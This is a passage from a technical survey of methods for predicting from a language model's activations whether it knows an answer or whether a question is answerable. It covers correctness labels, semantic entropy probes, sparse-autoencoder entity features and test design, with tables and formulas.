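| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The classifier trained on trivia transferred poorly except to arithmetic, which may be an easy case because a sum with longer numbers is harder for nearly any model. Even on arithmetic, its probabilities were poor. The Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.194 for arithmetic after training on trivia and 0.042 after training on arithmetic as well. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained classifier gave low probabilities to almost everything. Its Brier score there was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

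Transfer improved with model size, and more varied training data helped on GSM8K, which neither version had trained on. Kadavath and colleagues describe the generalisation as partial and note that the classifier might be learning how hard a question is in general, which they partly tested by comparing two models.

Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) by adding a new output to the model and fine-tuning the entire model with it, so P(IK) isn't a probe in the sense used here, although later papers often cite it as one. The training could have created the information the classifier uses. Their result shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not that the original model's activations already contained the prediction in a form a linear classifier could use.

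### Correct by luck

A model that guesses at random on the composite-number question described earlier answers correctly about 75% of the time. A classifier trained on success rates should predict 0.75 for this question, because the label counts every correct answer, including guesses.

If we know how often a guess succeeds, we can correct for it. Let $k$ be the probability that the model knows the answer and $g$ the probability that a guess is right when it doesn't. Then the success rate is

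$$p = k + (1 - k)\,g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{p - g}{1 - g}$$

With $p = 0.75$ and $g = 0.75$, $k$ is 0. A model that named a composite number 90% of the time would have $k = 0.6$. This calculation works for multiple-choice questions, where $g$ is one over the number of options if the model guesses evenly. For open questions, nobody knows $g$, so researchers try to choose questions where it is close to zero.

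*Inside-Out* does this systematically, keeping only four of 24 types of Wikidata question: who somebody is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. It rejected questions about capital cities because there are only about 200 capitals, and questions about professions because some professions are very common. It also rejected "Where is X located?", the form of the question about Benedict, because a correct answer could name a city, a state or a country.

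Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions too, and argue that there are so many possible countries and years that random guesses would rarely be right. But one of their questions asks which country Hungerford is in, and a model that had not seen the name in training could reasonably say the United Kingdom because the name sounds English. This counts as knowledge by the definition used here, because the model can supply the answer reliably, although it isn't a memory of Hungerford.

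### From trivia to birth years and school maths

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested whether a direction learned from trivia would predict success on other subjects. They used six unmodified open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a difference-of-means direction from its right and wrong answers to TriviaQA questions, then applied it to five other datasets.

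They compared it with two baselines. The first was an "assessor", a logistic regression trained to predict the same model's success from a numerical summary of the question. A separate OpenAI embedding model produced the summary, and the assessor did not use the tested model's activations. For the second, they asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

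| Test questions | Direction | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

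On TriviaQA itself, the assessor did better than the direction for five of the six models. Much of a model's success on trivia is therefore predictable from the question alone. The direction beat both baselines for every model by 6 to 12 points on birth years and 7 to 22 on cities. The direction's advantage was smaller on Olympic medals, where the assessor did slightly better for one model. On arithmetic, the 70-billion-parameter Llama's stated confidence beat its direction.

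Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information about the model's own abilities that isn't in the question's meaning. Their results support this, but the direction and the assessor differ in method as well as input. The direction uses a difference of means, while the assessor uses logistic regression. Lavi and colleagues found that logistic regression's performance dropped more when the dataset changed, even when both methods used the same activations. A difference-of-means assessor would show how much of the direction's advantage comes from the activations.

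The directions learned from the smaller datasets also varied. Those from cities and birth years were fairly similar to each other and to the trivia direction, but most of the others were nearly perpendicular, and some transferred badly. The researchers take this to mean that some directions capture features of a dataset that happen to correlate with correct answers. Trivia covers many subjects, so it has fewer such features.

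### Why GSM8K was different

No method predicted success on GSM8K well, partly because the direction learned from trivia transferred poorly. The researchers report decent results on every dataset when they trained and tested the direction on that same dataset, so the activations contain some information about success on GSM8K, but along a different direction from the one for trivia.

The three examples in the GSM8K prompt gave only a final number, so the models had to solve problems with several steps without writing out the steps. They got between 11 and 44% right. The label therefore records whether a model can give the right answer immediately, a much narrower ability than solving school maths problems.

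Lugoloobi and colleagues got better results on maths, with AUROCs above 0.7 for several models. They attribute the improvement to training a classifier on labelled successes and failures, and describe the earlier directions as unsupervised. But the difference of means also uses labelled successes and failures. A more likely reason is that they trained their probes on maths problems instead of trivia. Their models also solved most of the problems, so the successes and failures probably had different causes from those in the earlier study.

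They found that prediction became harder when a model reasoned for longer before answering. They ran GPT-OSS-20B at three reasoning settings:

| Reasoning setting | Problems solved | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

When the model reasons for longer, whether it answers correctly depends more on what it works out after the probe has read the activation. The neural network recovered much of the loss at the high setting, which could mean that the activation still contains the information in a form a linear probe can't read. The dip at the medium setting makes this explanation less convincing, and the neural network did far worse than the linear probe at predicting success rates on another set of problems. There were also few failures to learn from, since the model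 solved over 90% of the problems.

A model that doesn't recall the answer to a factual question while reading it probably won't produce the answer, so the activation before the answer is a good place to probe. When a model can work out the answer as it writes, that activation may come too early.

### Confidence and "I don't know"

In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' study, the "I don't know" replies lay farther toward the "wrong" end of the direction than ordinary mistakes. They counted as incorrect during training, so it isn't surprising that they fell on that side, but their position beyond the other errors is more informative. Retraining the direction without the refusals would show whether it depends on them.

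Individual examples also suggest that the direction follows something like confidence. Mistral 7B's high-scoring wrong answers included 1892 as the birth year of the writer A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. Its lowest-scoring correct answers included the birth year of Jim Carter, a British actor much less famous than Darwin. A measure of how familiar the model is with a person would produce the same pattern.

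Every question in the study had an answer, so this evidence concerns which answerable questions a model can answer, not answerability itself. The researchers never applied the direction to a question like the one about Mars, and their results don't show whether such a question would get a low score.

### Names that a model recognises

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, labelled entities instead of questions. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 models for facts about each, such as a player's birthplace. They called an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest. Their grading allowed small differences in spelling. They acknowledge that a model may guess some facts, or know an entity but not the facts they asked for.

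Then they searched sparse autoencoders for features that respond to one group but not the other. For each feature they measured how often it was active on the last token of a known name and of an unknown name:

$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

A feature that is active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.8, the difference between the two rates. They computed this score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four, so that it had to work for all of them. They chose an "unknown" feature in the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

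The resulting pair of features distinguishes real names from slightly altered ones. The known feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and the unknown feature on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The best features were in the middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown features were more active on these titles, and the known features were less active.

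To test whether the model uses these features, they steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown feature's direction made it decline almost every question, while adding the known feature's direction made it decline slightly fewer. When they changed the weights so that no part of the model could write along the unknown direction, it declined far fewer questions. Effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

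One question was about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The unmodified model declined to answer, but with the known feature added it made up an answer. In another example, adding the unknown feature made the model decline a question about a famous player.

These interventions were large, with added vectors about twice as long as the activations, so Ferrando and colleagues also steered with ten random features at the same strength for comparison. They also found a plausible mechanism in certain attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens. These heads copy facts from a name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more strongly to known names. Adding the unknown feature weakened this attention, even for known names. So the feature seems to affect whether the model retrieves facts as well as whether it declines to answer.

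This is stronger evidence that a model uses information about its own knowledge than a high AUROC would be. But the labels apply to names, so the features can't distinguish facts about the same person. A model may know where a player was born but not when, and the "known" feature on the player's name would be equally active for both questions.

Ferrando and colleagues ran a separate experiment with labels for individual questions. They excluded refusals and looked for features whose activation just before the answer differed between correct and wrong answers. The best feature in Gemma 2B had an AUROC of 0.73. They left out questions about basketball players because the model declined nearly all of them.

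On ordinary text, this feature is most active on statements about information that nobody has found out or disclosed, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. So a feature that predicts one model's errors also responds to the absence of public knowledge, and the two targets may overlap inside the model. This is a single feature in a small model, and the researchers didn't test it on unanswerable questions.

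### "The model knows this" and "this answer is right"

Some probes read the question together with a proposed answer, and predict whether the answer is right. *Inside-Out* explains how correctness labels can lead such a probe to detect the wrong thing. The usual method is to have the model answer many questions and label each question-answer pair. There are four possible cases:

| | The model knows the answer | The model doesn't know it |
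|---|---|---|
| The proposed answer is right | Known and right | Right by luck |
| The proposed answer is wrong | A slip | Unknown and wrong |

Models usually answer correctly when they know the answer and wrongly when they don't. For example, if a model knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions, it might get 45 of those right, and 5 of the other 50 right by luck. A probe that detects only whether the model knows the answer, and ignores the proposed answer, would then correctly predict whether the model was right on 90 of the 100 questions.

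Such a probe would fail if somebody asked it to choose between two answers to the same question, because it would give both the same score. Gekhman and colleagues therefore use what they call knowledge-aware probing:

1. Take questions that the model answers correctly with greedy decoding, which suggests that it knows the answer.
2. Use the greedy answer as the positive example.
3. Sample more answers to the same question at a high temperature, and use one of the wrong ones as the negative example.

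Now the model probably knows the answer in both classes, so detecting that it knows doesn't help tell them apart. In the earlier example, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a probe that ignored the proposed answer would be right only half the time. The researchers didn't train a probe in the usual way for comparison, so how much the remedy helps in practice is still untested.

Their scoring method guards against the same problem. For each question, they count how often the probe ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. An ordinary AUROC would compare answers across different questions, so a probe could score well just by detecting which questions the model knows the answer to. One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, though BMW makes an engine called B58. Gemma 2 9B's candidate answers included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones,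 which makes eight pairs. The model's own probabilities ranked three of the pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

With this method, the probe ranked answers better than the model's output probabilities did for all three models and all four types of question. For 56% of questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. The researchers added the reference answer to the candidates. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had never produced it.

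Correctness labels would mark all of these cases "unknown", which is right by the definition used here because the model can't supply the answer. But the model may still hold information about the answer, which these labels would miss. Some of the 9% may have another explanation. The positive training examples all matched Wikidata's wording exactly, while the negative ones were sampled at a high temperature, which tends to produce odd answers. The probe might have learned to favour tidy names like those in Wikidata, which is also the source of the reference answers.

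The mixture of knowing and being right is not a problem for a probe that reads the activation before the model answers. No proposed answer exists at that point, and the researcher wants the probe to detect whether the model knows the answer. The mixture is a problem only when someone uses the probe to check a particular answer.

### A prediction with conditions attached

Correctness labels support predictions about whether the model will answer correctly under the conditions that produced the labels. For example, on questions about the birth years of notable people, the direction learned from trivia predicts with an AUROC of 0.76 whether Mistral 7B's greedy answer will match the recorded year when the model is given three example questions and no supplied text.

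Anyone who changes the conditions needs new labels, or at least a new test. The maths results suggest that letting the model write out its working may turn many failures into successes and make the old probe unreliable.

The claim doesn't extend to questions without an answer. If the probe gave the Mars question a low score, it would correctly predict that the model would fail, but we couldn't tell from the score whether only the model lacked the answer or nobody had it.

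## Labels that record whether repeated answers agree

Correctness labels need a reference answer for every question. Researchers can avoid this requirement by asking the model the same question several times and recording whether its answers agree. The idea behind these consistency labels is that a model will repeat an answer it knows but make up a different one each time if it doesn't know. This is often true, but models also repeat mistakes, and some questions have more than one right answer.

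### Semantic entropy

A model might answer "1972" once and "He was born in 1972" the next time. The words differ but the answers agree, so a useful measure has to compare meanings. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) put two sampled answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. Their algorithm takes the answers one at a time and uses a language model to compare each with one member of every existing group. An answer that matches none starts a new group.

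Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. If $n_k$ of the $N$ answers are in group $k$, then

$$H = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} \ln \frac{n_k}{N}$$

Suppose we ask Mistral 7B ten times when Yokozuna was born, and it says 1972 four times, 1968 three times and 1970 three times. The entropy is

$$H = -(0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) \approx 1.09$$

The entropy is in nats because the logarithm is natural. If all ten answers are 1972, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0 because $\ln 1 = 0$. Ten different years would give an entropy of $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, which is the maximum for ten samples.

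This is the "discrete" version of the measure, which only counts answers. The paper's main version also uses the probabilities the model assigned to them, but Farquhar and colleagues found that counting worked about as well.

A model can still answer differently even if the entropy of its sampled answers is 0. For example, a model that gives one answer 90% of the time will give it ten times in a row about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$).

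The grouping can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others gave only 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the algorithm put them in separate groups and the model looked uncertain.

### Errors that depend on the random seed

Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to detect what they call "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. When they asked a model about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D, even though only the random seed had changed. They explicitly exclude errors that a model makes consistently, whether because its training data contained a misconception or because its reasoning is systematically flawed.

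They then tested how well semantic entropy predicts wrong answers of any kind. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, its average AUROC was 0.790. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, and a logistic-regression probe trained on correctness labels scored 0.687. So a large share of the errors on those datasets were probably arbitrary.

The tests don't cover answerability. Farquhar and colleagues used the original SQuAD, without the unanswerable questions that SQuAD 2.0 added. They argue that those questions are designed to induce mistakes and so don't cause confabulations in practice.

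### From ten samples to a probe

Measuring semantic entropy requires generating about ten extra answers to every question. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid this cost after training by predicting the entropy from the model's activations. They train the probe as follows:

1. Have the model answer a question with greedy decoding, and store the activation at a chosen layer and position.
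2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1.
3. Group these answers by mutual entailment and compute the semantic entropy.
4. Choose a threshold that splits the training questions into "high" and "low" entropy.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts "high" or "low" from the stored activation.

For step 3, the paper's printed formula divides each group's count by the number of groups. This is presumably a slip, because it would give the three groups of Yokozuna answers "probabilities" of 4/3, 1 and 1. Dividing by the number of samples, as Farquhar and colleagues do, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

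The threshold in step 4 is the value $\gamma$ that makes each class as uniform as possible. If $H_j$ is the entropy of question $j$, and $\bar{H}_{\text{low}}$ and $\bar{H}_{\text{high}}$ are the averages of the two classes, Kossen and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_{j:\,H_j < \gamma} (H_j - \bar{H}_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{j:\,H_j \geq \gamma} (H_j - \bar{H}_{\text{high}})^2$$

If four questions have entropies of 0, 0.3, 1.1 and 1.6, the threshold falls between 0.3 and 1.1. That split gives a total squared error of 0.17 within the two groups, compared with 0.86 and 0.65 for the other two possible splits. The threshold depends on the questions in the dataset, so the same ten answers can be labeled "high" in one dataset and "low" in another.

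The number of possible answers also affects the label. A yes/no question has at most two groups of direct answers, so its entropy can't exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. With a threshold of 0.7, every such question would count as "low", even if the model said yes five times and no five times. Kossen and colleagues noticed a related problem with BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that includes many yes/no questions. Their probe for Llama 2 7B did very well on BioASQ even at early layers, and they suspect that the task mainly required detecting yes/no questions.

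They tested probes at the last token of the prompt and at the last token of the greedy answer, just before the marker that ends it. At the end of the answer, the probes separated high from low entropy with AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. The probes did only slightly worse at the end of the prompt.

To check that the probe wasn't relying on spurious cues, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a text containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions of high entropy also fell, although it had not been trained on prompts with such texts. As in Kadavath and colleagues' experiment with the rodeo article, though, the probe could have responded to the text itself rather than to its effect on the model's answers.

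### Predicting errors on new datasets

Kossen and colleagues claim that probes trained on agreement labels predict errors on new datasets better than probes trained on correctness labels. They compared the two on TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and Natural Questions, using five models. Both types were logistic regressions and had to predict whether the model's greedy answer was wrong.

The two kinds of probe did about equally well on the dataset used for training. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 2.8 points in favour of the semantic entropy probes to 2.0 points against them, depending on the model and the length of the answers. Kossen and colleagues then trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the other three. The semantic entropy probes did better in this test for every model, by 2.2 to 10.5 points on average, but still did worse than measuring semantic entropy directly from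 ten samples.

Kossen and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that semantic entropy is internal to the model, while correctness depends on outside facts and on noisy grading, so entropy should be easier to read from activations. In support, they show that probes trained and tested on the same dataset predict entropy more accurately than correctness. But entropy can be easy to predict for shallow reasons, as seems to happen on BioASQ. Even when a label is easy to predict on one dataset, a probe trained there may not transfer to another.

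The other explanation is that correctness-trained probes learn patterns specific to the training dataset, such as which subjects the model often gets wrong. This fits Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' finding that some directions learned from narrow datasets transferred badly. However, a model's answers probably also vary more on subjects it often gets wrong, so a semantic entropy probe could learn the same shortcut. Kossen and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

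Training on a single dataset may also have hurt correctness probes more than semantic entropy probes. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) classifier transferred better after more varied training, so training correctness probes on several datasets might narrow the gap. For short answers, the transfer tests used activations from the end of the answer, so they don't show whether semantic entropy probes have the same advantage before the model answers.

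Farquhar and colleagues also found that a correctness-trained probe got worse on new datasets, but this isn't independent support, since the two papers share authors. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, compared semantic entropy with a correctness-trained probe on newer models. These are their AUROCs for detecting wrong answers on TriviaQA:

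| Model | Semantic entropy from samples | Correctness-trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Which method works better depends on the model, even when semantic entropy is computed from actual samples. For Qwen3, many questions had an entropy of almost exactly 0, and the model answered some of these correctly and others incorrectly. Phillips and colleagues didn't test transfer to new datasets, so their results neither confirm nor contradict Kossen and colleagues' main claim.

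They also show why AUROC can hide this problem. They set thresholds so that a model would answer only when its expected error rate was below a target. For Ministral 8B on BioASQ, the entropy-based methods could not get the error rate below 15% unless the model declined nearly all the questions, because some of the answers with the lowest entropy were wrong. Combining entropy with the correctness-trained probe lowered the error rate.

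### Five sets of ten answers

The table shows how agreement relates to the two targets. The sampled answers are hypothetical.

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Does the model know? | Is there an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin's birth year | 1809 every time | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Yokozuna's birth year | 1972 every time | 0 | No | Yes |
| Yokozuna's birth year | 1972 four times, 1968 three times, 1970 three times | 1.09 | No | Yes |
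| Name a novel by Charles Dickens | *Oliver Twist* four times, *Bleak House* three times, *Hard Times* three times | 1.09 | Yes | Yes |
| The year of the first Mars walk | "Nobody knows yet" every time | 0 | No | No |

A perfect semantic entropy probe would give one score to Darwin's birth year, the repeated error about Yokozuna and the Mars question, and a different score to both the scattered errors about Yokozuna and the correct answers about Dickens.

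The label for the Mars question depends on how the model has learned to respond to such questions. A model that reliably declines to answer gets an entropy of 0, while one that guesses a different year each time gets a high entropy, although neither model knows the answer. Ten replies of "I don't know" to the question about Yokozuna would also have an entropy of 0, even though none of them answers the question.

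If researchers treat refusals as another group of answers, a model that always declines will look as consistent as one that always answers correctly. They can avoid this by removing refusals before they group the answers, but then they need a separate label for questions that the model mostly declines.

### How often models repeat a mistake

The repeated error about Yokozuna matters more if such errors are common. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied errors on questions that a model can answer. They prompted a model with three example questions followed by each test question, and collected one greedy answer and five sampled ones. They counted the model as knowing the answer if all six were correct, which happened for about two-thirds of the questions from TriviaQA and one-third of those from Natural Questions.

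They then asked the same questions with different prompts, and the models got 3 to 14% of them wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox when prompted to be truthful and accurate.

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways and found that models made 9 to 43% of these errors with high certainty. The share measured by semantic entropy was 11 to 31% for Mistral 7B and three models trained to follow instructions. The high-certainty errors were more likely than other errors to recur when the prompt changed, so they weren't just noise.

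These figures are shares of the errors that a model made on questions it had answered correctly before, so they exclude every question it always got wrong. "High certainty" means that the certainty score exceeded a threshold that Simhi and colleagues had chosen to separate right from wrong answers, not that all the samples agreed.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) counted repeated failures more directly in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. For each question a model had got wrong, they generated six more answers with the same prompt. They also tested whether the model had the necessary knowledge, for example by asking it separately about the relevant facts. The table shows how often the model passed this test but got the original question wrong in at least five of the six new attempts. It also shows how well semantic entropy detected errors made by Llama 3.1 8B.

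| Dataset | Share of errors that persisted despite knowledge | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| ScientistQA (choosing between two scientists) | 34.7% | 0.53 |
| TriviaQA, with a passage | 11.2% | 0.71 |
| GSM8K | 47.1% | 0.50 |
| DROP (questions about a passage, often numerical) | 57.0% | 0.75 |

A model can be wrong six times without giving the same wrong answer each time. ScientistQA has only two candidates, so persistent errors almost always repeat the same name, and semantic entropy barely beat chance. On DROP the wrong answers could vary, which may be why semantic entropy did best there even though DROP had the highest share of persistent errors. Tong and colleagues tested for knowledge differently on each dataset, so the shares of persistent errors are only roughly comparable.

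The table also leaves out errors that a model repeats because it has learned something false. Tong and colleagues classed 47.6% of errors on TriviaQA as "wrong knowledge" because the model gave the wrong answer a clearly higher likelihood than the right one when it had no passage. They didn't use repeated answers to define this category, so the figure doesn't show how many of those errors were stable, though many probably were.

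The chance-level result on GSM8K probably has a different cause. SelfCheckGPT, which measures how much sampled answers contradict the original one, reached 0.79 on the same dataset, so the samples contained information about errors that semantic entropy did not capture. Mutual entailment may be a poor way to group long solutions to maths problems, since two solutions can reach the same number by different steps.

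Errors that a model repeats may become a bigger problem as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that larger models make far fewer inconsistent errors, but that the frequency of repeated errors stays the same or rises. If so, agreement will be weaker evidence of correctness in larger models, because a larger share of their errors will be repeated ones.

### Several right answers

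High entropy can be as misleading as low entropy. A model that knows many Dickens novels and picks one at random each time will have higher entropy than a model that knows only *Oliver Twist*, so the better-informed model would be labeled as more uncertain. If it chooses evenly among $m$ right answers, its true entropy is $\ln m$, which is 1.61 for five novels.

Statisticians distinguish "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from a lack of information, from "aleatoric" uncertainty, which comes from variation in the thing itself. The spread over Dickens novels is aleatoric, because more knowledge of Dickens wouldn't remove it. Farquhar and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't separate the two.

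An ambiguous question can have the same effect. Asked where Benedict is, a model might say Minnesota in some samples and Kansas in others, since both states have a place of that name. The school problem without Adam's score might also produce scattered answers, if the model assumed a different score each time. High semantic entropy can therefore result from a detail missing from the question, which is one ground of unanswerability, or from a gap in the model's knowledge, and the value alone doesn't show which.

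Measuring contradiction instead of mutual entailment would solve part of the problem. Two different birth years for Yokozuna contradict each other, but "1998" and "1 October 1998" don't, and neither do *Oliver Twist* and *Bleak House* as answers to a request for any Dickens novel. Minnesota and Kansas would still look contradictory, so the researcher would have to make that question more specific or leave it out.

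### Property of the model or of its output

Kossen and colleagues argue that semantic entropy is a better label than correctness because it is an inherent property of the model. If historians discovered that Yokozuna was born in 1972, the correctness label for Mistral's answer would change from 0 to 1, although the model would be the same. A probe reads only the model, so it has no direct access to the fact that determines this label. It would not have this problem with a label that records only how the model behaves.

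One objection to these labels is that agreement depends on the decoding method and the prompt. With greedy decoding, a model normally repeats the same answer, so every question would have an entropy of 0. Llama gave a different answer about Greenland when Simhi and colleagues changed the instructions but not the weights. Agreement among answers to one prompt can't reveal knowledge that the model holds but doesn't express under that prompt.

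This objection applies to correctness labels too, since they also depend on the prompt and the decoding method. Unlike agreement labels, though, they depend on whether the output is true. By the definition used here, a model knows an answer only if it can supply the correct one. An agreement label would be the same whether Yokozuna was born in 1966 or 1972, so it can't record whether the model knows his birth year, however accurately a probe predicts the label.

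A correctness-trained probe might still learn only how consistent the model is. If a model's activations were the same for a firmly learned false year as for a true one, no probe could tell them apart. There is some evidence that these probes learn more than consistency. Phillips and colleagues' correctness-trained probe often gave wrong answers higher risk scores than right ones among the questions with an entropy of 0 for Qwen3. Simhi and colleagues found that probes trained on right and wrong answers caught more high-certainty errors than methods based on the model's certainty did.

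In Simhi and colleagues' experiment, however, the models could answer the questions correctly when prompted differently, so they may have had the right answer stored while giving the wrong one. A model that had learned a false birth year would not have the correct one stored. A probe might still flag that model's error from other cues, such as how obscure the person is, but this would be weaker evidence that the probe detects a lack of knowledge.

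Agreement is therefore a poor definition of model knowledge, though it can be a useful substitute when researchers have no reference answers. When reference answers are available, using both agreement and correctness seems better than choosing one. Phillips and colleagues found only moderate correlations between semantic entropy and their probe trained on correctness, and combining the two generally detected errors better than entropy alone.

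### Claims about agreement

If a semantic entropy probe works well, the researcher can claim that the model's activations predict how much its answers will vary. The claim should state the prompt, the temperature, the number of samples, how the researcher grouped the answers, and the threshold. For example, the researcher could write, "The probe predicts from the last token of the prompt whether ten answers sampled at temperature 1 will have a semantic entropy above 0.7."

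A researcher needs some reference answers to turn agreement labels into a claim about knowledge. They could collect single-answer questions on which the model's ten answers agree, remove any refusals, and check 200 of the remaining answers. If 30 are wrong, agreed answers to such questions are correct about 85% of the time. The figure may be quite different for another model or subject, and the probe's own errors would lower it further.

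No similar check would justify a claim about answerability in general. Repeated answers to a question about the future will agree if the model has learned to decline such questions, but otherwise the model may give a different year each time.

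## Testing whether a probe separates the two targets

A probe that detects only one target can still score well on labels for the other. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how well.

A set of 1,000 questions might contain $u = 500$ that have no answer, $k = 300$ that have an answer the model knows, and $m = 200$ that have an answer it doesn't know. There is no fourth group, because a model can't know an answer that doesn't exist.

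Suppose a probe detects answerability perfectly and nothing else. It gives every answerable question a score of 1 and every unanswerable one a score of 0. A researcher who believes it detects knowledge tests it on knowability labels, so the 300 known questions are the positives and the other 700 are the negatives. Each known question outscores the 500 unanswerable ones and ties with the 200 unknown ones. If ties count as half, then

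$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{500 + 200/2}{700} = 0.857, \qquad \text{or in general} \qquad 1 - \frac{m}{2(u+m)}$$

Now suppose a probe detects only knowledge, again perfectly, and the researcher tests it on answerability labels. The 500 answerable questions are the positives. Of these, the 300 known ones outscore every unanswerable question, and the 200 unknown ones tie with all of them:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{300 + 200/2}{500} = 0.80, \qquad \text{or in general} \qquad 1 - \frac{m}{2(k+m)}$$

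Either figure would look respectable in a paper. The table keeps $u$ at 500 and $k$ at 300 and varies $m$.

| Answerable questions the model doesn't know ($m$) | Answerability detector on knowability labels | Knowledge detector on answerability labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 200 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The mistake is hardest to notice when $m$ is small, as it will be for a strong model on easy quiz questions. The model's error rate on answerable questions is $m/(k+m)$. If this rate is 5%, a perfect knowledge detector scores 0.975 on answerability labels, however many unanswerable questions the dataset contains.

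The formulas can also rule out an explanation for a probe's score. Wagner's models answered 28 to 42% of the answerable questions correctly, so a probe that perfectly detected knowledge would have scored only 0.64 to 0.71 on his answerability labels. His probes scored 0.97 or more, so they must have detected something other than knowledge, but that may have been the questions' genre rather than their answerability.

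### A knowledge test and an answerability test

Let $A(x, y)$ be the chance that a random question from group $x$ scores higher than one from group $y$, and let "unknown" mean answerable but unknown to the model. Each overall AUROC is then a weighted average of two comparisons:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{knowability}} = \frac{u\,A(\text{known}, \text{unanswerable}) + m\,A(\text{known}, \text{unknown})}{u + m}$$

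$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answerability}} = \frac{k\,A(\text{known}, \text{unanswerable}) + m\,A(\text{unknown}, \text{unanswerable})}{k + m}$$

Both averages include the comparison of known with unanswerable questions, such as Darwin's birth year with the first Mars walk. A detector of either target gets this right, so it reveals nothing about which target a probe detects. The researcher should report the other two comparisons separately:

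- **Knowledge test:** among answerable questions, does the probe score known ones above unknown ones? (Darwin against Yokozuna)
- **Answerability test:** among questions the model doesn't know, does the probe score answerable ones above unanswerable ones? (Yokozuna against Mars)

| What the probe detects | Knowledge test | Answerability test |
|---|---|---|
| Answerability only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Knowledge only | 1 | 0.5 |
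| All three groups, in order | 1 | 1 |

Both tests use the unknown group, so it has to be reasonably large. With 200 questions in each group, a useless probe will score between about 0.44 and 0.56 in 95% of samples.

Real probes give graded scores, which complicates the answerability test. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. Under a 50% threshold the question counts as unknown, but its success rate is higher than that of a question with no answer. A probe that predicted success rates perfectly would therefore score above 0.5 on the answerability test without detecting answerability. Using only unknown questions that the model never gets right in a large number of samples avoids this problem.

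A stronger test is possible when the source is a supplied passage, because the model may remember facts that the passage omits. A researcher can compare questions about those facts with questions that the passage answers but the model gets wrong. A perfect answerability detector would score every question in the first group lower than every question in the second, and a perfect knowledge detector would score every one higher. The answerability detector's AUROC would therefore be 0 instead of 0.5, while the knowledge detector's would still be 1.

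### Building the test set

The three groups should differ in as little as possible besides the two targets. One procedure is:

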